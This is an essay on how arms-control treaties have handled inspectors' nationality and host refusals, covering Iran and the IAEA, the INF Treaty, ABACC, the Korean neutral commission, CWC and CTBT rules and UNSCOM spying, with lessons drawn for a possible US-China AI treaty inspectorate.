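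Iran Daily's *Iran’s response to ’excessive demands’* (2023), citing Iranian media and a Western diplomat, reports that Iran withdrew the designations of eight inspectors, all French or German. Tasnim's *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German* gives the same nationalities. Iran said it was retaliating because the Europeans and the United States had abused the Board of Governors for political ends. On 4 October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that the inspectors came from three European countries with a record of "harsh political behaviors", and that "we removed the inspectors from those countries from the list". He did not name the countries. The third is presumably Britain, though neither press report mentions a British inspector.

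The IAEA complained in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) that Iran had used its right to refuse inspectors in a way that "directly and seriously" affected inspections, particularly at the enrichment plants. It never claimed that Iran had broken its agreement. Grossi also objected to Eslami's stated reason, calling it "extreme and unjustified" to tie an inspector's access to what the inspector's government says. On that principle, a state could bar a French inspector from an enrichment plant because a French diplomat gave a speech in Vienna.

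The report also calls Iran's stance unprecedented, which seems inconsistent with the anonymous diplomat's having made the same link between inspectors and their governments' policies in 2007. The stance may have been new in that a vice-president of Iran now stated it on the record, about inspectors whom the IAEA could not easily replace.

In its formal reply, published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran denies any effect on inspections. It points out that 119 people were still on the list and that it had approved eight new ones on 30 October. The eight or nine inspectors Iran had removed made up about 7% of the list, whereas Grossi said a third of the core group was gone. Both figures can be correct if the core group had about 25 members, because Grossi was counting only the inspectors who knew the enrichment plants best,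 not everyone who could enter the country.

Grossi wrote to Eslami on 31 October that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, which again came close to the test for a referral. Eslami answered that this had no legal basis, but that he was "exploring possibilities" to meet the request. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that the Board took no action at its next meeting. The Board did call on Iran to reverse the withdrawals in June 2024, according to a later IAEA report (2024). In November 2024, Grossi welcomed Iran's agreement to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, in a statement published by the IAEA (2024). This was half the number lost, and it came fourteen months after the withdrawals.

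Since the war of 2025, the argument has mostly been about whether inspectors of any nationality can enter certain sites. PBS's *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* reports that Iran has let the IAEA visit some nuclear sites but not the bombed ones. On 19 November 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

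### How common refusals are

The IAEA does not appear to publish figures on how often states refuse inspectors, probably because the details of designation are confidential between the agency and the state, as Fleming said in 2007. The anonymous Iranian diplomat claimed that other IAEA members also turn away inspectors who misbehave, but named no countries.

The public record is therefore skewed. Iran's refusals are well known because Iranian officials announced them or the IAEA protested. A government that wants to punish somebody has a reason to publicise a refusal, while one that suspects a candidate of working for an intelligence service has good reason to keep quiet. There may be many of these quiet refusals for each publicised one. Without a total count of refusals, outsiders also cannot check claims that one was unprecedented, as Davies said in 2010 and Grossi said in 2023.

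### Spying, retaliation and skill

A host may refuse an inspector to protect itself against spying, to retaliate against the inspector's government, or to get rid of someone who is too good at the job. An inspectorate would want to respond differently in each case. It could address a fear of spying by sending another inspector or having inspectors escorted more closely, and it might wait out a quarrel between governments. But a host that removes capable inspectors may be hiding something.

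One refusal can serve all three purposes, and the host's stated reason settles little, because a state with something to hide can always claim to be angry or afraid. Other evidence might help:

| Evidence | Protection against spying | Retaliation | Removing capable inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the IAEA proposes the name, or after a suspected leak | Soon after sanctions or a hostile vote | After an awkward finding, or before a sensitive visit |
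| Who goes | People with suspected intelligence links, or all nationals of a rival | Nationals of the offending countries, skilled or not | Specialists, whatever their nationality |
| Replacements the host will accept | Equally skilled people whom it does not suspect | Equally skilled people from other countries | Less skilled people |
| What might reverse the refusal | New information about the person, or better safeguards on site | A political concession | Little, while there is something to find |

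Iran's 2007 ban looks mainly like retaliation. It followed sanctions, parliament had asked for it, and it was so broad that Iran did not seem to be singling out specialists. Iran may have excluded the Belgian inspector for a different reason, to protect information, but its evidence for the leak is not public.

Iran's 2010 letter came ten days after an awkward report and one day after new sanctions, so its timing does not show which prompted it. Iran's choice of inspectors suggests that the sanctions were not the only reason. It removed only two of about 150, both of whom knew its sensitive facilities, and it complained about what they had reported. If Iran had only wanted to retaliate for the sanctions, it could have barred citizens of the countries that voted for them.

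The timing in 2023 and Eslami's own words both point to retaliation. His explanation deserves some weight because it was awkward to give, and Grossi promptly used it against Iran. But retaliation does not explain everything. Iran had already removed one experienced inspector before the September announcements, so anger at those announcements cannot have caused that removal. France and Germany are also among the few countries with commercial enrichment plants, so they are likely places to find people who understand such plants. A ban on their citizens would remove expertise even if Iran had not intended that. According to a report in Daily Sabah, the ban shut out most of the IAEA's enrichment specialists.

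The IAEA could probably resolve much of this from its own files. Nationality explains the choice if Iran removed every French and German inspector, including recent recruits, but it was a pretext if Iran kept the recruits and removed only the enrichment specialists. The experience of the eight people Iran approved in October 2023 also matters, because eight centrifuge experts would have made up for much of the loss, unlike eight beginners. Neither Iran nor the IAEA has published these details.

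Iran also seems to have treated the exclusion of Americans partly as something to trade. Eslami said in May 2025 that Iran had "always tried not to accept" inspectors from hostile countries but would reconsider Americans if it reached an agreement with Washington, Daily Sabah reported. Better relations might make spying less likely, or at least less dangerous, but an agreement would not change whether a particular inspector was a spy.

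Timing would probably be even less useful for explaining refusals between the United States and China, because the two governments impose restrictions on each other so often that almost any refusal would come within weeks of some grievance. Proposing replacements would be a better test. If Washington turned down the engineer from Beijing, the inspectorate could propose a second Chinese engineer with the same skills, and then an equally skilled inspector from a third country. A host that feared Chinese spying should accept the third-country inspector. If it refused all three and then accepted somebody who had never trained a large model, the inspectorate would have good grounds to suspect that the host objected to the inspectors' skills. The inspectorate could run this test without asking the host for its reasons, but it would need to employ three people with those skills.

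## Which nationalities treaties have sent

Treaties have handled inspectors' nationality in nearly opposite ways. The INF Treaty of 1987 required every inspector to be a citizen of the rival state, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accuser's citizens from the team when one member accuses another of cheating. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through a joint agency. After the Korean War, each side nominated countries it was willing to call neutral to supply inspectors.

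### Rivals at the factory gate

The INF inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required inspectors to be "citizens of the inspecting Party." Each party could send teams to the other's missile bases, in addition to the inspectors living beside the factories at Votkinsk and in Utah.

Votkinsk was a closed city near the Urals where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed. The two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. The SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. American inspectors measured the railcars, later X-rayed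 them, and could have a canister opened eight times a year. In Utah, Soviet inspectors watched 400 to 500 vehicles a week leave a plant that had made motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The resident inspectors at Votkinsk never entered the plant. They monitored the gate and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, which was enough because a missile could only leave on a large vehicle. Teams visiting missile bases could enter buildings, but only those big enough to hold an item the treaty covered. Because inspectors only had to look for large objects, the host could keep many of its other secrets. Limiting access by size would do little to protect an AI developer, because a model can be sent out over a cable and the developer's best ideas may fit on one page.

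The director of the FBI chose the American agency's deputy director for counterintelligence, and both governments restricted inspectors' movements. Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure if their escorts agreed. In a letter that Harahan prints, Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who lived at Votkinsk, wrote that inspectors had to ask a full day ahead and were often refused. The Soviet team in Utah spoke to service clubs and a church congregation, always with American escorts, but could not visit private homes.

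The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over the X-ray scanner. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised objections, including about its safety and how the Americans would store its data. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when the Soviets took it away and sent out two more unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was running by the end of the month.

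The American inspectors had two advantages because they came from a rival state. Their government had good reason to take up their complaint, and it controlled the treatment of Soviet inspectors on its own territory. Harahan says that whatever happened at one plant influenced the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah so often that the American commanders flew there to see for themselves when they were home on rotation. Harahan's account is the inspection agency's own history, so it probably favors the agency's inspectors, but it does include the quarrel over the scanner.

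The citizenship rule did not restrict who employed the inspectors. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, because the Pentagon wanted to keep its new agency small. An AI treaty could also allow privately employed inspectors, since most people who understand large training runs work for companies.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the inspections in the United States among themselves, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a website on Russian arsenals. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a state's team include inspectors from other member states, such as its allies, from the start. A British statute reproduces these rules as *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992).

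### Neighbours with a joint agency

Brazil and Argentina each developed uranium enrichment in the 1970s and 1980s outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried about what the other intended. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which inspectors from each country check sites in the other. Most inspectors work for nuclear organisations at home and serve ABACC when it needs them for a mission.

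As at Votkinsk, the inspector comes from the state with the most reason to be suspicious. But an ABACC inspector acts for a body that both governments own, and the two hold the same number of seats on the commission that runs it. The inspectors also tend to know the work, because they come from the same kind of industry as the people they inspect.

Outsiders might reasonably worry that Argentina and Brazil would go easy on each other when inspecting each other's nuclear sites. Both have enrichment technology that they would like to keep from foreign competitors, and in 2004 Brazil gave this as its reason for screening part of its centrifuges at the Resende plant from IAEA inspectors. As a safeguard, the IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions, under an agreement that it signed with them and ABACC in December 1991.

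ABACC, the joint Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspection agency, is a weak precedent for the United States and China because Argentina and Brazil reconciled first. Their presidents had been touring each other's once-secret enrichment plants since 1987, four years before the agency existed. Regular joint inspections probably deepened the trust between the two countries, but there is little reason to think inspections could have created it.

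### The neutral nations in Korea

Rivals that won't accept each other's inspectors can use neutral ones instead. The best-known attempt at this is the Korean armistice of July 1953. It barred both sides from bringing in troops or weapons except to replace those they already had, and it set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance.

Each side in the Korean armistice chose half the commission. The UN Command, led by the United States, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while China and North Korea nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, according to Przystanek Historia's *Deaths of Polish communist officers in Korea*. The armistice counted a nation as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies could easily qualify. China and North Korea had also proposed the Soviet Union, and the UN Command had proposed Norway, a NATO member, before the negotiators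 dropped both.

Inspection teams lived at designated ports of entry in the North and the South, and mobile teams could go elsewhere if either side alleged a serious violation. The two pairs of countries had equal numbers of members on each team, so neither pair could outvote the other.

The accusations began almost at once. In 1954 the Swedish member reported to the United Nations that there had been no control in North Korea "for many months", according to *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a June 1956 New Zealand newspaper comment in Papers Past. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, William Sebald drafted a charge that the Czech and Polish members had prevented effective inspection in the North and that the Communist side had failed to report what it brought in. Time magazine wrote that the teams moved freely in the South, but that in the North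 the Communist members obstructed them wherever there was a violation to find. South Korea's government called the Poles and Czechs spies and wanted them out.

*Time* and the State Department were hardly impartial, and the UN Command had picked Sweden. Still, the Swedes had less reason than Washington to invent an empty inspection record, since it reflected badly on their own mission. A hint also comes from the other side. Tomáš Smetánka's chapter on the Czechoslovak delegation's first year, in the Czech conference volume *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, is titled "Under Chinese Command".

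Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision* reports that only three teams remained on each side by May 1956. The Swedes had already recommended abolishing the commission, and at the end of May the UN Command announced that it would expel the teams from the South. The commission, including its Polish and Czechoslovak members, then recommended unanimously that the teams withdraw. The North agreed on condition that the commission could still send mobile teams when necessary. According to the Office of the Historian's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, the American general Robert Gard refused that condition on 7 June, and the withdrawal went ahead.

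In Papers Past's *U.N. Decision in Korea*, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* accuses the United States of giving a free hand to South Koreans who wanted to attack the North. That was propaganda, but the United States did have a motive besides the obstruction for wanting the commission removed. The State Department's historians cover the effort to remove it in the same chapter as the question of bringing advanced weapons into Korea, and American nuclear artillery arrived in January 1958. By then, inspectors in southern ports would have been inconvenient for the Americans as well.

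The commission survived without inspecting anything. Dodis (2023), the Swiss diplomatic archive, records that Sweden and Switzerland are still at Panmunjom on the border, but Czechoslovakia's role ended in 1993 and Poland's in 1995. North Korea had pushed them out after their communist governments fell. The two countries were arguably more neutral by then than in 1953, which suggests North Korea had always wanted friends on the commission.

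The Korean case is therefore evidence against letting each side nominate its own neutrals and giving the two groups equal weight. In an AI version, one side might nominate Britain and Japan, and the other Russia and Pakistan. Korea is weaker evidence against neutral inspectors in general. It is unclear whether an all-Swiss team would have done better in the North, where the government controlled the trains and could have kept any team away from them.

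### Non-aligned scientists for a test ban

In the test-ban talks, which opened in Geneva in 1958, the argument over inspectors was mostly about the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States and Britain wanted 20 on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew that offer and said that each country's own instruments would be enough. Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, then to seven, and the talks stalled with the Soviet Union at three. Daley calls the final numbers, neither of which came from a seismologist, political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

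Soviet leaders said openly that they expected Western inspectors to spy. They had some grounds for this, since they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals in May 1960. An inspection team would have gone to parts of the Soviet interior that foreigners could not otherwise visit, to look for evidence of a secret military programme.

Non-aligned inspectors might have answered that objection. In April 1962 eight countries outside the two alliances, including India, Sweden and Brazil, proposed an international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned states, to judge suspicious tremors. If instrument readings were inconclusive, the country where the tremor occurred could invite the commission to visit. Both superpowers agreed to discuss the plan, but they read it differently. The Soviet Union took the invitation to be voluntary, while the United States thought an inspection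 had to be compulsory to be useful.

So the dispute moved from the inspectors' nationality to whether the host had to admit them. A Burmese seismologist was presumably less alarming than an American one, yet the Soviet government would not promise to admit either. Perhaps it thought that whatever a neutral inspector saw would reach Washington anyway. It may also have found espionage a convenient objection to a treaty it wanted on other terms. Changing the inspectors' nationality would not have resolved either problem.

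### International staff, and when their nationality counts again

The IAEA and the OPCW send international officials, and a finding by a team of mixed nationality is harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

An inspector's nationality still matters when the inspector has international status, as Iran's treatment of French and German inspectors showed. Treaty drafters seem to have agreed, because two treaties with international inspectors make nationality relevant again when one state accuses another.

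Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the team for a challenge inspection may not include nationals of the state that requested it or of the state being inspected. The rule is in Part X, paragraph 2 of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The same sentence appears in Part II, paragraph 9 of the test-ban treaty's Protocol, which also limits the team to 40 people except during drilling (U.S. Department of State, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on the treaty, says the exclusion is meant to help keep inspections objective and to avoid even the appearance of favouring either state.

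The exclusion depends on who made the request, so it protects a host less than it might seem to. If the rule in both treaties applied to AI and China requested an inspection in Texas, no Chinese inspector could join the team. But if Pakistan made the request, Chinese inspectors would be eligible unless the United States had already struck them from the list. The rule also doesn't exclude inspectors from the requesting state's allies.

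The requesting state can still ask to send an observer. The host may refuse, but the final report will record the refusal. Article IX, paragraph 12 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) sets this rule and allows the observer to come from a third country. Article IV, paragraph 61 of the test-ban treaty follows the same pattern. It gives the host 12 hours after the inspection is approved to answer, and allows no more than three observers when several states request the inspection. FAS's *Article IV*, from the same American commentary, adds the US view that a host needs reasonable grounds to refuse and may not use the 12 hours to stall. An observer can come from the treaty's list of inspectors, so a specialist barred from the team by nationality may still travel as an observer.

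Under the chemical weapons rules, the observer can go to the edge of the site with the team but can go inside only as far as the host allows. The observer may make recommendations, which the team can ignore, and may contact their own embassy throughout. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings. In the Texas case, the engineer from Beijing could wait outside the data centre while a Brazilian and an Indian read the training code. If the inspectors then explained their findings in any detail, the engineer might learn much of what the exclusion was meant to protect. An AI treaty would need to specify how much the team may tell an observer. This matters less in a chemical weapons inspection, when the finding is that a nerve agent is present.

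All of this has barely been tested. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first five years, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) still treated such an inspection as something new when it argued that the United States and its allies should have requested one before bombing Syrian sites in 2018. Test-ban officials have only rehearsed inspections. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) mentions past exercises and one they planned for 2025.

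### How common each arrangement is

Andersson Sundén and colleagues took their figures on who inspects from a database at Uppsala University. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, using the same database to sort 99 verification mechanisms by type of inspector. A mechanism here is one way of checking compliance, and a treaty may have several.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
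|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% (58 mechanisms) | 53% |
| An institution | 5% (3 mechanisms) | 47%, of which 26 points are bodies the treaty created and 21 are existing bodies |

ABACC, a joint agency between two countries, is the sort of case one would expect among the three bilateral exceptions.

Institutions also run nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. That is plausible, but challenge inspections are concentrated in multilateral treaties, where institutions are common. If all 13 were multilateral, one would expect institutions to run about six even without any special preference for them in challenge inspections. The difference between six and nine could easily be chance.

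*Who Watches?* counts 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties. Neither explains the difference, but it does not change the percentages because both count the same 99 mechanisms. A bigger problem is that the mechanisms are not independent choices. Negotiators copy from other treaties, as the identical exclusion rules for chemical weapons and nuclear tests show, and a treaty with five kinds of inspection is counted five times. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements that let governments oversee AI laboratories and building towards an international inspectorate later, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient.

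How often treaties have used each arrangement does not show which works best, and neither do the results. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems of either kind, whether rivals inspected each other's missiles or the IAEA inspected under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities, although it used the same kind of international civil servants as the system under the Additional Protocol.

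## When inspectors have been used for spying, or accused of it

An international inspectorate can still end up serving one government. The best-documented case is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. In 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had listened to Iraq's security services through equipment it installed for UNSCOM, and had kept some of what it heard. Newspapers reported much more, which the US government declined to discuss.

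### Borrowed experts and borrowed intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. Iraq could not freely export oil until it did. UNSCOM handled everything except the nuclear work, which the IAEA led with UNSCOM's help.

Iraq could not veto UNSCOM's inspectors. A plan the Security Council approved in October 1991 required it to "accept unconditionally the inspectors" UNSCOM chose, according to a United Nations chronology. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, saw this as a clear break with earlier IAEA practice. In an interview for a Yale oral history project, Ekeus (2000) recalled that Iraq had vetted the IAEA's inspectors before the war, and that they had to be "the right nationality".

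UNSCOM relied heavily on seconded staff, partly because the Council did not want to create a permanent bureaucracy and partly because few people had the necessary skills. In an earlier interview, Ekeus (1998) said that six or seven countries supplied almost all the experts on biological weapons. Germans knew Iraq's Scud missiles best, because the East German army had owned Scuds. China declined to lend any missile experts. Ekeus understood its reluctance, because specialists who work side by side for months begin to compare how they do things at home.

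Each expert signed a contract promising to report only to Ekeus and to take no instructions from home. Ekeus thought most kept the promise. But according to a Boston Globe article quoted by the American media watchdog FAIR (2002), inspectors remained on their own governments' payrolls. Many presumably expected to go back to their old jobs.

The inspectors also needed to know where to look. Ekeus wrote to many governments asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and only the United States replied to the first round of letters. It later lent a U-2 spy plane with an American pilot, whom UNSCOM formally commanded. Time reports that more than 40 countries eventually contributed in some way, and that Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

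### Iraq expels the Americans

In a letter on 29 October 1997, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, gave UNSCOM's American staff seven days to leave. He also asked UNSCOM to withdraw the U-2 and called UNSCOM a "cover" for an American spy plane, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus that summer, suspended operations the same day. In a press briefing published by the United Nations (1997), Butler called himself "nationality-blind" and asked whether the British would be next. He said that the plane flew on UNSCOM's orders and its film belonged to UNSCOM.

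Aziz and Butler also disagreed about how many of UNSCOM's staff were American. Aziz claimed that 32% of its personnel were, while Butler said 14% of the regular staff, according to IPS's *IRAQ* (1997). Both figures may have been roughly right. Butler had about 160 full-time staff, including 100 in Baghdad, of whom ten were American. But UNSCOM also used about 1,000 people a year, many of them on short assignments, and he admitted he didn't know how many of those were American. Iraq had more reason to worry about the short-term experts, because UNSCOM built its search teams around them.

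Iraq carried out the expulsion on 13 November. Butler refused to split his staff by nationality and withdrew almost all of them, 78 people, six of them American. He noted that one of Iraq's lists of Americans mistakenly included several Britons, a Canadian and a Dane.

Aziz argued that UNSCOM could do its job without Americans, and that sanctions would never end while a hostile government had so much influence over it. If Butler had given way, UNSCOM would have lost only six people, but a state under compulsory inspection would have chosen its own inspectors. His refusal left Iraq without working inspectors for about a week, until Russia negotiated the return of the full staff. The issue came back in January 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating with a team that it said had too many Americans and Britons, according to a later part of the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology.

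### What American intelligence did

Iraq ended inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Newspapers published the first detailed reports of spying three weeks after the strikes, and over the next two months they described two separate eavesdropping operations.

UNSCOM itself began the first eavesdropping operation. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, defected and revealed that the units guarding the president were also hiding the weapons. The inspectors decided to listen to those units' communications. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and a leading inspector, obtained radio scanners from Israeli intelligence, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, according to Time. British analysts went through the recordings, 99% of which were useless. Ekeus later confirmed that UNSCOM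 had listened to Iraqi communications, but said that he had made the effort multinational and that a country other than the United States led it.

Time reports that in March 1998 American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic listening devices, which sent what they picked up to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) quotes Ritter's complaint that the Americans had "bullied their way in". Ritter said the Americans had not once briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites a report that Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, did receive the results relevant to disarmament.

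The second operation was worse for UNSCOM. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to Baghdad. From 1996 the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, stresses two differences from the earlier case: UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the operation, and the information collected had nothing to do with banned weapons.

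| Subject | What American officials confirmed | What the press reported | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to Iraq's security units | They installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request and kept material that did not concern weapons | Agents posing as UNSCOM staff planted automatic devices in March 1998 | Whether UNSCOM received its share, and whether Butler gave up control |
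| Antennas in the camera system | Nothing specific | Technicians working for US intelligence intercepted military messages from 1996 | Whether UNSCOM's leaders knew; Butler and Ekeus both said they did not |
| Help for the air strikes | Unnamed officials said the recordings could point to targets but helped "only moderately" | Information gained through UNSCOM helped to choose targets in December 1998 | How much the planners used it, if at all |
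| CIA staff on inspection teams | Nothing specific | Ritter wrote that nine were in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 | Whether they had any part in the coup |

The official denials were narrower than they sounded. Asked whether UNSCOM's staff were spies, Butler answered "Absolutely not!", as quoted in RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He also said that UNSCOM had used American help for disarmament, which does not rule out the Americans using UNSCOM for something else. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in attempts to overthrow the Iraqi government. His statement did not cover intelligence gathered for other purposes. But an unnamed White House aide told Time that spying on Iraq was "the whole purpose of UNSCOM".

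Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said he had "only rumours" that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He added that neither he nor his staff could see American intelligence files, so his lack of evidence proved little. One of his advisers said anonymously that UNSCOM had "directly facilitated" an American intelligence system in breach of its mandate, according to The Irish Times' *UNSCOM colluded with US*.

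The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than the evidence for the radio listening, because it comes from unnamed officials and documents that the newspaper did not reproduce in full. Still, the White House and the State Department could have denied the story but chose not to comment directly. In 2000, Ekeus would not say whether anyone had run an undercover operation inside UNSCOM, but he thought that if someone had, it was "stupid beyond belief" because it gave Russia and others a reason to attack the inspectorate.

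### How the need for intelligence gives governments a hold

An inspectorate that checks only declared sites can work from the host's own list. UNSCOM had to find what Iraq had left off its list, so it depended on tips from governments with satellites, spies and defectors. Those governments chose what to pass on, and Ekeus found much of the early material "biased by a particular political agenda" because the senders wanted to steer him. A government may point inspectors to a building because it suspects a violation there or because it wants to know about the building for other reasons, and the inspectors usually can't tell which.

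Help with analysis creates a further problem, because whoever listens to a recording to find out whether it concerns weapons also hears everything else on it. When inspectors made the recordings themselves, UNSCOM at least knew what it was giving away, but once the signals went straight to the NSA, UNSCOM could see only what the Americans chose to send back.

In Iraq the same units hid the weapons and protected the president, so a recording that helped the inspectors could also help someone planning an air strike. American officials blamed Iraq for this overlap, with some reason, but that does not justify the United States keeping the parts of the recordings that UNSCOM did not need.

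Ekeus had some success in keeping UNSCOM independent of governments. He listened to advice from individual members of the Security Council but told them that only a joint decision by the Council would bind him. He removed the names of foreign suppliers from the inspection reports he gave to governments, and refused to give those names to the US Congress. In his view, UNSCOM came to know more about Iraq's weapons than any single intelligence service because it combined tips from many countries with its own findings. This knowledge made UNSCOM harder to mislead but also a more valuable target for spies.

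An AI inspectorate that had to look for secret data centres would face a similar problem. If American officials told it that a building near Hangzhou contained undeclared chips, the inspectors would have to consider whether the officials suspected a banned training run or just wanted a look at the laboratory inside.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of seconded experts. In December the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained.

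UNMOVIC's staff were UN civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. As Ekeus pointed out in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), UNSCOM's contracts had imposed much the same duty, so the formal change was small. In practice, however, an inspector's salary and next promotion no longer came from a ministry at home. The resolution also called for recruitment from the broadest possible geographical base, and for technical and cultural training.

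Iraqi oil money paid for UNMOVIC, as it had for UNSCOM in its later years. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the Security Council gained a larger role in managing the new body and limited its independence. The Council's larger role reduced the risk that one government would control the inspectorate, but gave each of Iraq's friends on the Council more opportunity to slow it down.

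Hans Blix, the former IAEA head who now ran UNMOVIC, still accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that it flow only one way, into the inspectorate. A drawback of this rule is that governments never learn what became of their tips, so they can't improve them and may decide to share fewer.

The main worry about expertise concerned UNSCOM's veterans, who knew the Iraqi scientists and the gaps in their stories. Some advisers told Blix to hire none of them. Ekeus called them the best imaginable, though they had been his own staff. He also noticed that Iraq had rarely complained about routine monitoring of known sites, whereas searches for hidden ones had caused the confrontations. An inspectorate that avoided difficult searches would therefore seem to be getting on well with its host. Time similarly predicted in 1999 that monitors who worked harmoniously with Iraq would do so by avoiding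 serious inspections.

UNMOVIC's record gives these fears little support, but the record is short. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. They found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and they supervised the destruction of dozens of them. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and neither did the Americans who searched after the invasion. It is harder to say how well the new staff would have done in Iraq in 1991, when it had much more to hide.

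### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran's recent complaints about the IAEA go well beyond its earlier refusals of individual inspectors. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that documents captured from Israel showed that the agency had passed the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to Israel. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials then accused Rafael Grossi, the Director General, of helping to bring about the war by issuing a critical report. Grossi replied that the report contained little new information and had not caused the war.

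His reply addressed the report, not the alleged leak of names. That accusation rests on documents that outsiders have had no good way to authenticate. Even a genuine leak would be hard to trace to the IAEA, since some of the names were already public. For example, the Security Council listed Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani in a 2007 sanctions resolution, so Israel, which killed him in June 2025, did not need an inspector to identify him.

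Iran repeated the charge in November 2026, when its nuclear chief, Eslami, accused Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

But spying has not been Iran's main stated reason for keeping inspectors away from the sites that the United States and Israel bombed. On 22 June 2026, US Vice-President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return. Iran's foreign ministry said the next day that it had no plans to admit them to the damaged sites, according to AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026).

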